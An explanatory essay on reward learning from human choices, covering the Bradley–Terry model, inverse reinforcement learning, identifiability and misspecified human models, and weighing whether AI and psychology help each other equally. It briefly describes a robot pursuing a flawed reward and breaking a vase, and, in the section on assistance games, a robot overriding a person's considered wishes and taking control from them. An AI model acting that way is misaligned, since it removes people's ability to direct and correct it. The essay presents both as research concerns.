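# Learning reward functions from human preferences, and what AI and the study of people gain from each other

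## Why reward functions are learned from people, and the claim under test

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number, and the rule that assigns it is the reward function. The rule is easy to write for a board game, where a win can earn one point and a loss none. But nobody knows how to write it for most of what people want from machines, such as a tidy room or a helpful answer. Researchers therefore try to learn the reward function from people, either by observing what they do or by asking them to choose between examples. Developers of chat assistants use the second method on a large scale and call it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

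Inferring what a person wants from their choices requires an assumption about how people choose. Psychologists and economists studied that question long before computer scientists needed an answer, so AI can borrow from their work. The study of people can also benefit from AI, since machine-learning models now predict human choices in psychological experiments. The strong form of the claim is that understanding humans can improve AI as much as AI can explain human behaviour. Reward learning is a good place to test this claim, because a mistaken idea about people leads to a machine that does the wrong thing.

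### A robot with a cup of tea

Suppose a household robot has to carry a cup of tea from the kitchen to an armchair. The agent is the robot's control program. The state is everything relevant to the next action, including the robot's position, whether the cup is full, and whether a vase on the floor is intact. An action is a step in some direction, and the policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The designer writes a reward function that gives 10 points for delivering the tea and subtracts 1 point for every step, to discourage unnecessary steps.

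The return is the sum of the rewards over the whole trip. A straight route of four steps has a return of 10 − 4 = 6, and a detour of six steps has a return of 10 − 6 = 4. Training pushes the policy towards the higher return, so the robot learns to take the straight route and breaks the vase standing on it. The learning worked correctly, but the designer forgot to include the vase in the reward function.

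In longer tasks researchers usually give later rewards less weight. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, state the goal in its standard form, which is to find the policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ (the discount factor) a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, ten points that arrive four steps from now count as 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.6. For a language model, the prompt plays the part of the state and the whole response that of the action. Many RLHF methods then treat each prompt separately, which leaves a single reward to maximise.

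### Why hand-written rewards fail

The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase. If the penalty is 5, the straight route is worth 1 and the detour 4, so the vase stays intact. If the penalty is 1, the straight route is worth 5 and the vase breaks as before. The designer therefore has to think of the vase and weigh breaking it correctly against steps and cups of tea, then do the same for the rug, the cat and the sleeping child.

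People are bad at producing such lists. Robohub's *Learning preferences by looking at the world* illustrates this with household examples such as clean floors, and adds that the room contains some of the missing information. The people who live there have already arranged it to suit themselves, so most changes will make it worse. For example, an intact fragile vase suggests that somebody has taken care of it.

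A reward function can also look complete and fail later. *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* (Langley, Cirstea and colleagues, 2022), a review of how humans and machines infer the mental states of others, describes hand-written rewards as proxies that may work well in the situations the programmer had in mind and badly in new ones. A designer who tested the tea robot in a flat without vases would have had no chance to notice the gap.

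Some goals can't be written down as a list at all. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book on the method, Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different chatbot, and asks which is better. Most readers will have a favourite, but a program can't check their choice the way it can check an answer to who is president of the United States.

An alternative to learning a reward function from people is to reward something easy to measure that correlates with what they like. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) tests this approach in the cooperative card game Hanabi, where players see everyone's cards except their own. The study looked for measures of an AI player's behaviour that can be computed without human participants and still predict whether people will like the AI as a partner. Most of them had correlations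 with human preference of only 0.2 to 0.5, which, when squared, means that each accounts for between 4% and 25% of the variation on its own. Developers of such players have often assumed, without checking, that an AI that scores well with copies of itself or with other AIs will also please human teammates. One card game cannot settle the matter for all tasks, but Hanabi is small and self-contained, with a clear score, so an approach that fails there is unlikely to work in a less controlled setting such as a kitchen.

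### From choices to rewards

Instead of writing the reward function, the designer can show somebody a recording of each trip and ask which was better. The designer can also use demonstrations, physical corrections and even a person's decision to switch a robot off. All of these methods need a choice model, which is an assumed rule that links what a person wants to what they choose. People do not always give the same answer when asked the same question twice, so the usual choice models assign a probability to each possible choice.

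Most of them go back to a rule that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. The rule assigns every option a positive value v, and the chance of choosing an option is its value divided by the total value of all the available options. If the detour has value 3 and the straight route value 1, a person picks the detour 75% of the time. With a third route of value 1, the chances become 60%, 20% and 20%, but the odds between the first two remain three to one. Under Luce's rule, the odds between two options never depend on what else is available.

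That makes the rule convenient but sometimes wrong. Suppose the third route is a near copy of the detour, also with value 3. The rule now gives the straight route one chance in seven, about 14%, down from 25%. A person who sees the two detours as the same has no reason to change and would still pick the straight route one time in four.

Values in Luce's rule must be positive, while rewards can be negative, so modellers set v equal to e raised to the power of the reward. For two options A and B with rewards r(A) and r(B), the result is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

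P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The expression on the right is the logistic function of the difference in reward. When the rewards are equal, each option has a 50% chance of being chosen. When they differ by 1, the option with the higher reward has a chance of 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. That chance rises to 88% for a difference of 2 and 95% for a difference of 3.

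To learn a reward, one uses the formula in reverse, inferring rewards from choices. If a person chose A over B in three of four comparisons, the odds are three to one, and the best-fitting difference between their rewards is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. With thousands of comparisons between different pairs, a computer searches for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. Liu and colleagues point out that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, this is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the options' features. The fitted function is the reward model, and the policy then trains on it as it would on a hand-written reward function.

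The formula contains no direct measure of how strongly a person feels, so it estimates the strength of a preference from its consistency. If someone chooses A every time, the best-fitting difference grows towards infinity even when they only slightly prefer A, while someone who cares a great deal but answers carelessly appears almost indifferent.

### When the data run out, and when the model is wrong

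Adding 100 to both rewards multiplies every term of the fraction by e¹⁰⁰, which cancels, so the choice probabilities don't change. No number of comparisons can therefore distinguish trips worth 4 and 3 from trips worth 104 and 103. This is a question of identifiability, that is, whether unlimited data of a given kind would be enough to recover the reward function, or at least one that leads to the same best behaviour.

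Here the missing constant is harmless, since the better trip is still better by the same amount. But a constant added to each step can change which trip scores higher. Adding 2 points to every step in the tea example raises the four-step route from 6 to 14 and the six-step detour from 4 to 16, so the detour now wins. Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot reveal such a constant, because it adds the same amount to both.

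A reward function that gives zero everywhere makes every policy equally good, so it is compatible with any behaviour. Langley and colleagues also report a result by Sören Mindermann and Stuart Armstrong that, when we don't know how rational a person is, even a complete record of what they would do in every situation does not determine what they want. Somebody who walks around the vase may value it and plan well, or may want it broken and plan very badly. Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that the designer has to add assumptions that observation cannot supply.

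A different problem, misspecification, arises when the assumed choice model does not match how people choose, so the data lead to a definite but wrong answer. Rohin Shah, a researcher who has worked on learning rewards from biased people, gave an example on the podcast AXRP (2020). Asked today, he might prefer two chocolates in 31 days to one chocolate in 30. On day 30, he might take the one chocolate immediately instead of waiting another day for two. Suppose a program collects equal numbers of both kinds of answer and fits a Bradley–Terry model that ignores when he gave them. The estimated difference is zero, so the program treats him as indifferent between one chocolate and two. In fact, his choices depend on timing in a regular way that the model cannot represent. More data of the same kind would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

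A choice model can go wrong in many ways. People may judge a clip by how good the decisions in it are (roughly, by regret) rather than by its outcome, and they may perceive probabilities in the distorted way that prospect theory describes. Lambert mentions that people's preferences can also shift as they label many examples in a row, while the usual model treats each answer as independent of the last.

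### The two-way claim

These troubles are the best argument for bringing in the study of people. If behaviour alone cannot determine the reward, the missing assumptions must come from elsewhere, and Langley and colleagues want to take them from psychology and neuroscience. They reason that people manage to work out what others want, so people must have suitable assumptions, either built in or learned. That is plausible, but it does not show that researchers can extract those assumptions from brain scans or experiments in a form that a program can use.

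As evidence, the review cites a neural network that needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old infant. An infant learning this way would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day. The review therefore concludes by calling for closer collaboration between psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists. Nearly all the help it describes goes from the human sciences to AI.

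Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, give a more precise account of what AI might borrow. A forward model predicts what people will do from what they believe and want, and an inverse model infers what they believe and want from what they do. The Bradley–Terry formula is a forward model when it turns a reward difference of 1 into a 73% chance of choosing the higher-reward option. It becomes part of an inverse model when it is used to infer a reward difference of 1.1 from three choices out of four. Because the inference relies on the forward model, an error in that model leads to an error in the inference. Engineers commonly assume that people are rational apart from some random noise, but Ho and Griffiths say that the assumption of rationality is false.

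Ho and Griffiths also describe a case in which a finding about people led to a new algorithm. James MacGlashan and colleagues asked participants to train a program by giving it rewards. When a beginner program made a moderately good move, people rewarded it generously. When an expert program made the same move, they gave it little reward or even a negative one, because they expected better of it. A standard learner misinterprets this feedback because it treats it as a fixed score for the move. The researchers built an algorithm that treats the feedback as a judgement of the move relative to the learner's current policy. Ho and Griffiths think that designing machines around the way people interact may in turn bring new insight into those interactions.

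*The Psychological Science of Artificial Intelligence* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) describes most clearly how psychology and AI inform each other. Yan and Zhang write "psychology > AI" where psychological research informs AI technology, and "AI > psychology" where the technology informs psychological research. Their example of "psychology > AI" is AlphaGo, the Go program that beat a world champion, which they trace to research on reinforcement learning in human brains. The example is weak, partly because one of the two works they cite for the inspiration dates from 2019, two years after the paper on AlphaGo. Go is also one of the few tasks in which the reward function is trivial to write, so the program needed no theory of what people want.

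Lambert traces the word "reward" to experiments on animal learning and "reinforcement" to the psychology literature, but much of the field's mathematics came from optimal control, a branch of engineering. Psychology's clearest contribution to reward learning may be the choice rule, which is more than sixty years old.

As an example of "AI > psychology", Yan and Zhang point to Centaur, a language model that Marcel Binz and colleagues trained further on some ten million choices by 60,000 participants in psychological experiments. It predicted behaviour better than existing specialised models. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) describes how AI influenced psychology earlier. Early AI and computer science helped to turn the field away from behaviourism in the mid-twentieth century, and neural networks offered new answers to old questions in the 1980s. In both periods AI gave psychologists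 ideas about how a mind might work, whereas Centaur gives them predictions. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) warns that a model can predict very well without having found the causes of what it predicts. Centaur may be one of many models that fit the same data, which is the identifiability problem again, now for psychologists.

None of this establishes the "as much as" in the claim. Yan and Zhang describe influence in both directions but do not measure it. *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning* (2024) describes an uneven exchange, in which psychologists, linguists and neuroscientists use deep learning to build better models, while AI researchers borrow from cognitive science at least to evaluate their systems, if not to build them. Langley and colleagues allow for the contrarian view that language models might learn to infer mental states simply by growing larger,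 with no further help from cognitive science. Language models have grown a great deal since 2022, but their developers still commonly fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry formula. They therefore still need a choice model, though they have not had to adopt a better one.

### Two senses of co-evolution

Writers on this subject often use the word "co-evolution", but they mean different things by it. It can mean that two fields of research contribute to each other, as when psychologists improve a choice model and engineers provide a tool for studying choices. The two-way claim is about this exchange between fields.

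It can also mean that people and machines change each other. Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Coevolution*, define it as a process in which humans and AI algorithms continuously influence one another. Their main case is the recommender system, which suggests videos, products or routes. Users' choices become its training data, its suggestions then influence what users choose, and those choices go into the next round of training. *Social Physics* (2026) describes the same loop and reports a curious effect of it: recommendations can widen the range of things each person chooses while narrowing the range across the whole population. (Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, take the word more literally still, and model humans and AI systems as two populations under natural selection.)

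The choice models above assume that a person's reward function stays fixed while the machine learns it. A machine that changes what people want violates that assumption. Proof that recommenders change their users would therefore matter to reward learning, though it would not show that psychology and AI research help each other. Such changes are hard to detect in the usual data, which, as Pedreschi and colleagues observe, typically record what users chose but not the recommendations that came before.

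### What would count as evidence

Good evidence for the first half of the claim, that understanding humans improves AI, would be a comparison between two systems that have the same data and differ only in their model of human choice, where the system with the more accurate model does more of what people want. Showing that the study of people inspired an AI method is not enough. The comparison should also use real people, because if simulated people choose according to the model the system assumes, success shows only that the method works when its assumption is true.

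If the advantage disappeared as data accumulated, that would count against this half. Something like this happened in a comparison by Rohan Choudhury and colleagues, reported by Langley and colleagues, of ways to steer an autonomous car near a human driver. One program modelled the driver as approximately pursuing an unknown reward, and another used a neural network to predict the driver's actions directly. The reward model did better when data were scarce, so knowledge of people can reduce the data needed, but the neural network overtook it when data were plentiful. The network did much better when the assumptions about the driver were badly wrong, so false assumptions about people can be worse than none.

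To support the second half of the claim, that AI explains human behaviour, a model should predict choices accurately for new people and for experiments unlike those in its training data, and do so better than existing psychological theories. An explanation also requires an account of why people choose as they do that an experimenter could test by changing something and observing the result. A network that predicts choices without providing such an account, or whose success depends on patterns found only in the experiments it was trained on, would support the weaker claim that AI can forecast behaviour.

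Even with good evidence for both halves of the claim, "as much as" cannot mean equal amounts, because we have no common unit for measuring a better robot and a better theory. A fair reading is that both directions should pass similarly strict tests, which show that something measurable gets worse without the other field's contribution.

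## Inferring what people want from what they do

Asking people to compare recordings takes up their time, while data on their ordinary behaviour is often easy to collect. Carmakers, for instance, can record how their customers drive. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function that would explain such behaviour. It suits tasks that people perform easily but could not describe as a reward function. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives walking and driving as examples.

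A robot that has learned that a person wants tea and no broken vases can work out a new route in an unfamiliar kitchen, which it couldn't do if it had only copied the steps the person took in another kitchen.

### From behaviour to reward

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formulated the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They had two uses in mind: teaching machines a skill by demonstration, and finding out which reward function a natural system is optimising. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give bee foraging and birdsong as examples of the second use. Van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, note that the same mathematical framework applies to robots that imitate people and to economic studies of choices made over time.

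Ng and Russell assumed that the demonstrator behaves optimally, so that in every state no other action would lead to a better future. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains their central theorem, which turns this into a condition on the rewards. For every alternative action a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward of each state, γ is the discount factor, and I is the identity matrix. P₁ contains the probabilities of moving between states when the demonstrator acts as observed, and Pₐ contains those for the alternative action. (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state, which is the discounted return the demonstrator will collect from there on. Multiplying it by P₁ − Pₐ compares the average value of the states that the two actions lead to. This average must be at least as high for the observed action as for the alternative.

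If a person can spend each minute of the evening in the armchair or the kitchen and always chooses the armchair, the condition reduces to R(armchair) ≥ R(kitchen). Rewards of 10 and 0, respectively, satisfy it, as do 1 and 0, or −3 and −7. Rewards of 0 and 0 also satisfy it, since a person who gains nothing in either place cannot do better by moving.

To choose among these answers, Ng and Russell added two criteria. They limited the size of the rewards and looked for the reward function that makes the observed action beat the next best one by the widest margin. They also penalised large rewards so that most states would get zero. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the first criterion gives the armchair 1 and the kitchen −1. A computer can solve the problem quickly by linear programming, but neither criterion is based on knowledge of people, and the kitchen gets −1 even though nobody has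 observed that the person dislikes it.

Usually the program has only recordings of some trips, not the whole policy. For this case, Ng and Russell describe the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as a car's speed, and the program searches for the weights in rounds. It starts with a random policy and finds the weights under which the demonstrator does better than that policy by the widest margin. It then trains a new policy on those weights, adds it to the list of policies to compare with the demonstrator, and looks for better weights.

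The assumption of perfect behaviour causes trouble as soon as real people are involved. Somebody who chooses the armchair 99 times and the kitchen once can only be optimal if the two are worth exactly the same. In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues replaced the assumption with a probability for each possible route, which *X-MEN* (2022) writes out as

P(route) = e^R(route) / Z

where R(route) is the route's return and Z is the sum of e^R over all routes. (If chance affects where an action leads, the formula also needs the probability of those moves.) This is Luce's rule applied to whole routes. For the cup of tea, with a return of 6 for the straight route and 4 for the detour, a person takes the straight route 88% of the time. The program then searches for the reward function that makes the recorded routes most probable.

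The method takes its name from the principle of maximum entropy, which Ziebart used to derive it. Many policies reproduce the demonstrator's averages, for example one broken vase in every ten trips. The principle is to pick the most random of these policies, which adds no assumptions beyond the data. Gleave and Toyer explain that the original version is biased towards risky actions when outcomes depend on chance, because it also counts the randomness of the world. A later version, maximum causal entropy, counts only the randomness in the person's choices. Both versions treat any departure from the best action as a random mistake.

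Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning keeps a probability for every candidate reward function instead of settling on one:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

The last term is the prior, the probability of each reward function before anyone observes the person. For the middle term, researchers often use a Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an action is proportional to e^(αQ). Q is the return from taking the action and then behaving optimally, and α measures how reliably the person picks the better action. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also mentions a model in which the demonstrator is rational except for occasional lapses.

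Suppose the program considers two possibilities equally likely. Either the person does not care about the vase, so the straight route is worth 6 points and the detour 4, or breaking the vase takes away 5 points, so the straight route is worth 1 and the detour still 4. With α = 1, a person who does not care takes the detour 12% of the time, and one who cares takes it 95% of the time. After one detour, the probability that the person cares rises from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.12), or 89%, and a second detour raises it to 98%. How much the program can conclude from a detour depends on how reliable it takes people to be. With α = 0.5, the first detour raises the probability only to 75%.

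Gleave and Toyer report that by 2022 the Bayesian method had worked only in fairly simple environments, while maximum-entropy methods had scaled to learning from images and controlling simulated bodies. Neither approach removes the original difficulty. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a current textbook, still calls the problem inherently ill-posed because infinitely many reward functions could explain the same behaviour. Some differences between these reward functions are harmless, such as when one gives exactly twice the reward of another. Others matter only in situations the demonstrator never met, where a robot would most need the reward function.

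### How people read each other's goals

People solve a similar problem whenever they guess what somebody is up to. Psychologists call the general ability to work out what others believe and want theory of mind. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people have an idea of how a sensible agent would pursue a goal, and run that idea in reverse:

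P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

This is the Bayesian formula again, with a goal in place of a reward function. In the study's model, a goal is a restricted kind of reward function, because every step carries a negative reward proportional to its length until the agent reaches the goal. The probability of an action again rises exponentially with its expected value, and the parameter β serves the same purpose as α. Baker and colleagues point out the connection and cite Ng and Russell.

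In the first experiment, 16 people from MIT's pool of participants watched a dot move through a simple maze towards one of three places, marked A, B and C. The researchers told them that the dots were intelligent aliens, each with a goal. Each animation stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. The 99 animations differed in the dot's path, the position of C and the wall in the middle of the maze.

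Some of the mazes differed only in whether the wall had a gap. When the wall was solid, the shortest path to both A and B went round it, and people who saw the dot go that way gave the two goals similar ratings. When the wall had a gap, the shortest path to B went through it, and people who saw the dot go round the wall instead rated B much lower, although the dot's movements were the same.

Baker and colleagues compared these judgements with three versions of inverse planning. In the first, the agent has one fixed goal; in the second, the goal can change on the way; and in the third, the agent may visit a subgoal first. They also tested a rule of thumb, that the agent wants whatever it has just moved towards. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw longer paths and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. In a third experiment, 23 people saw complete paths and predicted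 which way the dot would go from a new starting point. The correlations with people's average judgements were as follows.

| Assumption about the agent | Goal partway | Goal in hindsight | Next path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best figures are very high, but in the first experiment the rule of thumb comes within 0.01 of the best model because most paths were easy to interpret. The two differed when the last few steps pointed equally to A and B but the earlier path did not. In one such case, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, as inverse planning predicts, while the rule of thumb predicts about equal ratings. Another weakness is that no version did best on all three tests. Knowing that people use inverse planning also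 does not tell us which goals they will consider in a new situation, and the researchers had to specify those goals separately for each task.

Still, this is a good example of AI helping to explain people. Economists, computer scientists and others had developed mathematics for planning, which gave psychologists precise predictions that they tested by changing the maze and observing the result. But the model explains how people interpret behaviour. People may wrongly expect others to take efficient routes, so the model can describe observers well and still be poor at predicting which routes people take.

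### Wants or mistakes

All the models so far treat errors as random. Real errors often have a pattern, as when people repeatedly underestimate how long a job will take. A program designed for random errors will treat a repeated mistake as a preference.

It would be natural to let the program learn how people go wrong at the same time as it learns what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why this cannot work without further assumptions. They describe a person by two things, a reward function and a planner. The planner is everything that turns wants into actions, including biases, habits and limited foresight. An observer sees only the resulting policy. Suppose somebody always walks round the vase. At least four explanations fit:

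- The person wants the vase intact and plans well.
- The person wants it broken and reliably does the opposite of what would achieve that.
- The person wants nothing and would walk this way whatever the rewards were.
- The person wants to make exactly these movements, each for its own sake, and takes whichever action pays off immediately.

More observation does not help the program tell the first two explanations apart. If it starts by assigning each a 50% probability, it will still do so after a thousand detours, because both predict every detour with the same probability. Any reward function fits the behaviour when paired with a suitable planner.

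Scientists usually settle such cases by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. The second explanation is almost as short as the first, because it only adds two minus signs. The third and fourth need little more than the policy and a line or two of code. A realistic account of a person would be much longer, because it would have to specify each bias in detail. In one experiment they cite, for example, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A preference for simplicity therefore tends to favour the empty explanations over the true one.

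The argument about minus signs is a proof, provided the programming language is reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that every realistic account is long, and they support this with informal arguments.

They also give an example in which the two opposite explanations are both quite human. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only four tens could beat. Bob has been playing confidently, but Alice calls instead of folding. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob is unlikely to hold four tens. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he does hold them. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but they lead to the same action.

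Anyone who knew Alice would watch what she does when she can see Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, but argue that such an observer already assumes a lot about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions". People often agree on who is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions.

The result is less serious than it might seem, because its proof allows for every conceivable planner. Even a weak assumption that people are usually competent rules out the person who always does the opposite of what they want. The maze experiments can be read as measuring such assumptions. Observers expected the dot to move efficiently and mostly keep its goal, but allowed for occasional changes. However, people can share a false assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that judgements of rationality differ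 between cultures, and that one person may judge the same choice differently after hearing an argument.

### Modelling particular errors

One reply is to build in the kinds of error that psychologists have already described. Armstrong and Mindermann report that Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* and a related paper. Their programs inferred a person's preferences together with specific biases, such as planning only a short way ahead and hyperbolic discounting. In hyperbolic discounting, the value of a reward falls steeply over the first days of waiting and more slowly after that. A common formula is

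value = amount / (1 + k × delay)

This explains the choices in Rohin Shah's example, where he prefers two chocolates in 31 days to one in 30, but takes the one on day 30. With k = 2 and the delay in days, one chocolate in 30 days is worth 1/61 and two in 31 days are worth 2/63, which is nearly twice as much. On day 30, one chocolate now is worth 1 and two tomorrow are worth only 2/3. The program can now infer that he likes two chocolates twice as much as one and is impatient.

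The program considers only the kind of planners that psychologists chose for it, so this does not refute Armstrong and Mindermann, but it does show how useful such a choice can be. It is unclear how the program would handle people whose errors are not on the list, and there are hundreds of known biases.

In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to have the program learn the biases from demonstrations of several similar tasks. An early anonymous version, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a promising first try, started with a planner that was rational apart from noise and adjusted it to fit a demonstrator with systematic errors. So even here the program began by assuming that people are nearly rational. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports that Shah's team concluded that learning biases without prior knowledge is difficult.

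According to Hong and colleagues, Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan found in 2021 that a program that knows what type of irrationality a person has can sometimes learn more from that person than from a perfectly rational one. For example, a walker might pass a nearby café worth 1 point on the way to a distant one worth either 2 or 8. A patient, rational walker goes to the distant café in both cases, so an observer can't tell from the choice which value is right. A short-sighted walker who counts the distant café at a quarter of its value goes there if it is worth 8 and stops at the near one if it is worth 2. An observer who knows about the short-sightedness can therefore tell the two cases apart. An observer who thinks the walker is rational will see the stop at the near café and wrongly conclude that the distant one is worth less than 1.

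### How accurate the model of people has to be

Nobody will ever have a perfect model of human behaviour. If a slightly wrong model could give a very wrong reward function, improving the model would bring little benefit until it was perfect. Hong and colleagues therefore asked how the error in the inferred reward depends on the error in the model.

They describe the reward function by a set of numbers θ, and measure the reward error as the squared distance between the true θ and the inferred one. They measure the error in the model with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The divergence is zero if the model is exactly right, and about 0.04 if a person takes the detour 90% of the time and the model predicts 80%. The program infers θ in the usual way, by finding the value that makes the demonstrations most probable under the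 assumed model.

Their first result is that when actions are continuous, such as how hard to fire an engine, a slightly wrong model of the demonstrator can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For any assumed model, any set of demonstrations and any limit on the divergence, however small, there is a possible demonstrator for whom the reward error is more than half of the largest possible squared distance. This demonstrator stays within the limit in every state and for every reward function, and their most likely actions are exactly the ones recorded. If θ can take any value, the error has no upper limit.

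The proof works by changing the demonstrator's behaviour only at the recorded actions. For example, a pilot might have a special liking for a thrust of exactly 0.731, but not for 0.730 or 0.732. A spike that narrow hardly affects the divergence, which averages over all possible actions. But the program learns only from the recorded actions, so the spikes affect everything it learns. Hong and colleagues consider such a demonstrator unlikely in practice, and this seems right, because constructing one requires knowing the data in advance and placing an oddity at every point.

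Their second result rules out such cases with a condition called strong log-concavity. As θ varies, the logarithm of the probability of each action must curve downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least some positive number c. Roughly, an action that has become less attractive as a reward rises must not become attractive again as it rises further. Hong and colleagues illustrate this with a person who prefers chocolate to vanilla and who will not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. If the condition holds for both the real person and the assumed model, then

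average squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The average divergence covers only the states that the person visits under the true reward function. With c = 0.5 and a divergence of 0.04, the average squared error is at most 0.16, so the typical error is at most 0.4. The bound on the squared error is proportional to the divergence, so halving the limit on the typical error to 0.2 requires cutting the divergence to a quarter, 0.01.

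The condition is more restrictive than the ice-cream example suggests, and Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates it. They also assume that the data determine the reward uniquely, which sets aside the problem that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. Their theorem shows that, under their assumptions, the upper bound on the reward's error falls as the model improves. They say this means a better model will always give a more accurate reward, but the error could still rise for a while below the bound.

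For particular biases the guarantee can also be very loose. Hong and colleagues show that if a person discounts the future by γ* and the model assumes γ̃, the divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

With five actions, rewards of up to 1 and discount factors near 0.9, this is about 1,000 times the difference between the discount factors. An error of 0.01 in the discount factor would then allow a divergence of 10, so it gives almost no guarantee.

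The experimental results are more encouraging than these numbers. In the first set of experiments, simulated people moved through small grids containing a goal of unknown value, a less valuable stopping place and patches of lava, and 30% of their moves went in an unintended direction. Some underestimated this risk, and others were short-sighted. In the second set, they landed a spacecraft in the game Lunar Lander, and the program had to infer the position of the landing pad. Some misjudged the power of the engines, and others had not finished learning to fly. In both sets, a small divergence went with a small reward error, and the error grew less than proportionally as the divergence increased.

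Hong and colleagues then collected flights from ten real people, who often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a program to imitate these flights and treated it as the true human policy. As they moved the assumed model step by step from a near-perfect pilot towards this policy, the error in the inferred position fell. This is evidence from human behaviour, but the researchers improved the model by mixing in more of the policy they had defined as correct, which required no new discovery about pilots. A stricter test would check whether a psychological theory of why people misjudge gravity improves the inference for new pilots.

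The bound is still important to the two-way claim because, if its conditions hold, psychologists' work can be useful to engineers before there is a complete theory of human choice. Each reduction in the divergence tightens the guarantee. Without such a result, the claim that understanding people improves AI would depend on the hope that models of people will become almost perfect.

The formula favours accurate prediction, but accuracy alone does not satisfy the conditions. The inference also needs a model of how behaviour changes when the reward changes. A large neural network trained on human choices might predict better than any theory, yet still lack such a model. If it predicted exactly what people do, but would predict the same whatever they wanted, it would match the third explanation of the person who walks round the vase. Its divergence would be zero, but its predictions would not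 vary with θ, so c would also be zero and the bound would be uninformative. Researchers can study how behaviour depends on the reward directly by giving people a known goal and observing how they pursue it, as Hong and colleagues did with the landing pad and as experimental psychologists do routinely. This assumes that participants care about the goal they are given, which is a fairly mild assumption when the experiment pays them for reaching it.

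### People who act in order to teach

In the methods described so far, the machine only watches the person act. An assistance game treats them as two players with the same reward function, which only the person knows. Both benefit when the machine learns what the person wants, so the machine has a reason to watch, ask or wait, and the person has a reason to make this learning easy. A machine that is unsure of the reward function also has a reason to accept correction, because an order to stop is evidence that it was about to do something the person dislikes.

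How far that reason holds depends again on the model of the person. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an argument by Smitha Milli and colleagues that a robot should not blindly obey an irrational person if it is to serve that person's preferences. The "darker side of that argument", they add, is that such a robot would take control away from the person. If it mistakes a considered wish for a blunder, it will override the wish while trying to help.

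The game also changes what a demonstration means. Somebody who cooks a chicken for dinner works efficiently. Somebody who is showing a beginner how to do it may wash their hands slowly and in full view, so that the beginner notices. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, give this example and build a model of it in three steps. The first is the Boltzmann model of a person who is simply doing the task. The second is an observer who uses Bayes's rule to infer the reward function from what that person does. The third is a demonstrator who thinks about this observer and chooses a route according to what the observer will conclude:

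P(showing a route | R) ∝ P(observer infers R | route)^α

Suppose one route would leave the observer 60% sure of the right reward function and another would leave the observer 90% sure. Here, α measures how hard the demonstrator tries to be clear. With α = 1, the demonstrator picks the clearer route 60% of the time, and with α = 4, about 84% of the time. The best demonstration rules out the alternatives. For example, 2, 18 and 202 are better than 2, 2 and 2 for teaching somebody what an even number is.

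Ho and colleagues tested the model on 59 people recruited online, who moved through a grid with three possible goals. The researchers told half of the participants to reach the goal and the other half to show a partner where it was. For the two goals where the model predicted a difference, the people showing a partner the goal took the more revealing route an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for the others. They also swerved more on the way to the third goal, a difference the model had not predicted. Ho and colleagues suggest that these participants were trying to signal that they were heading straight for it.

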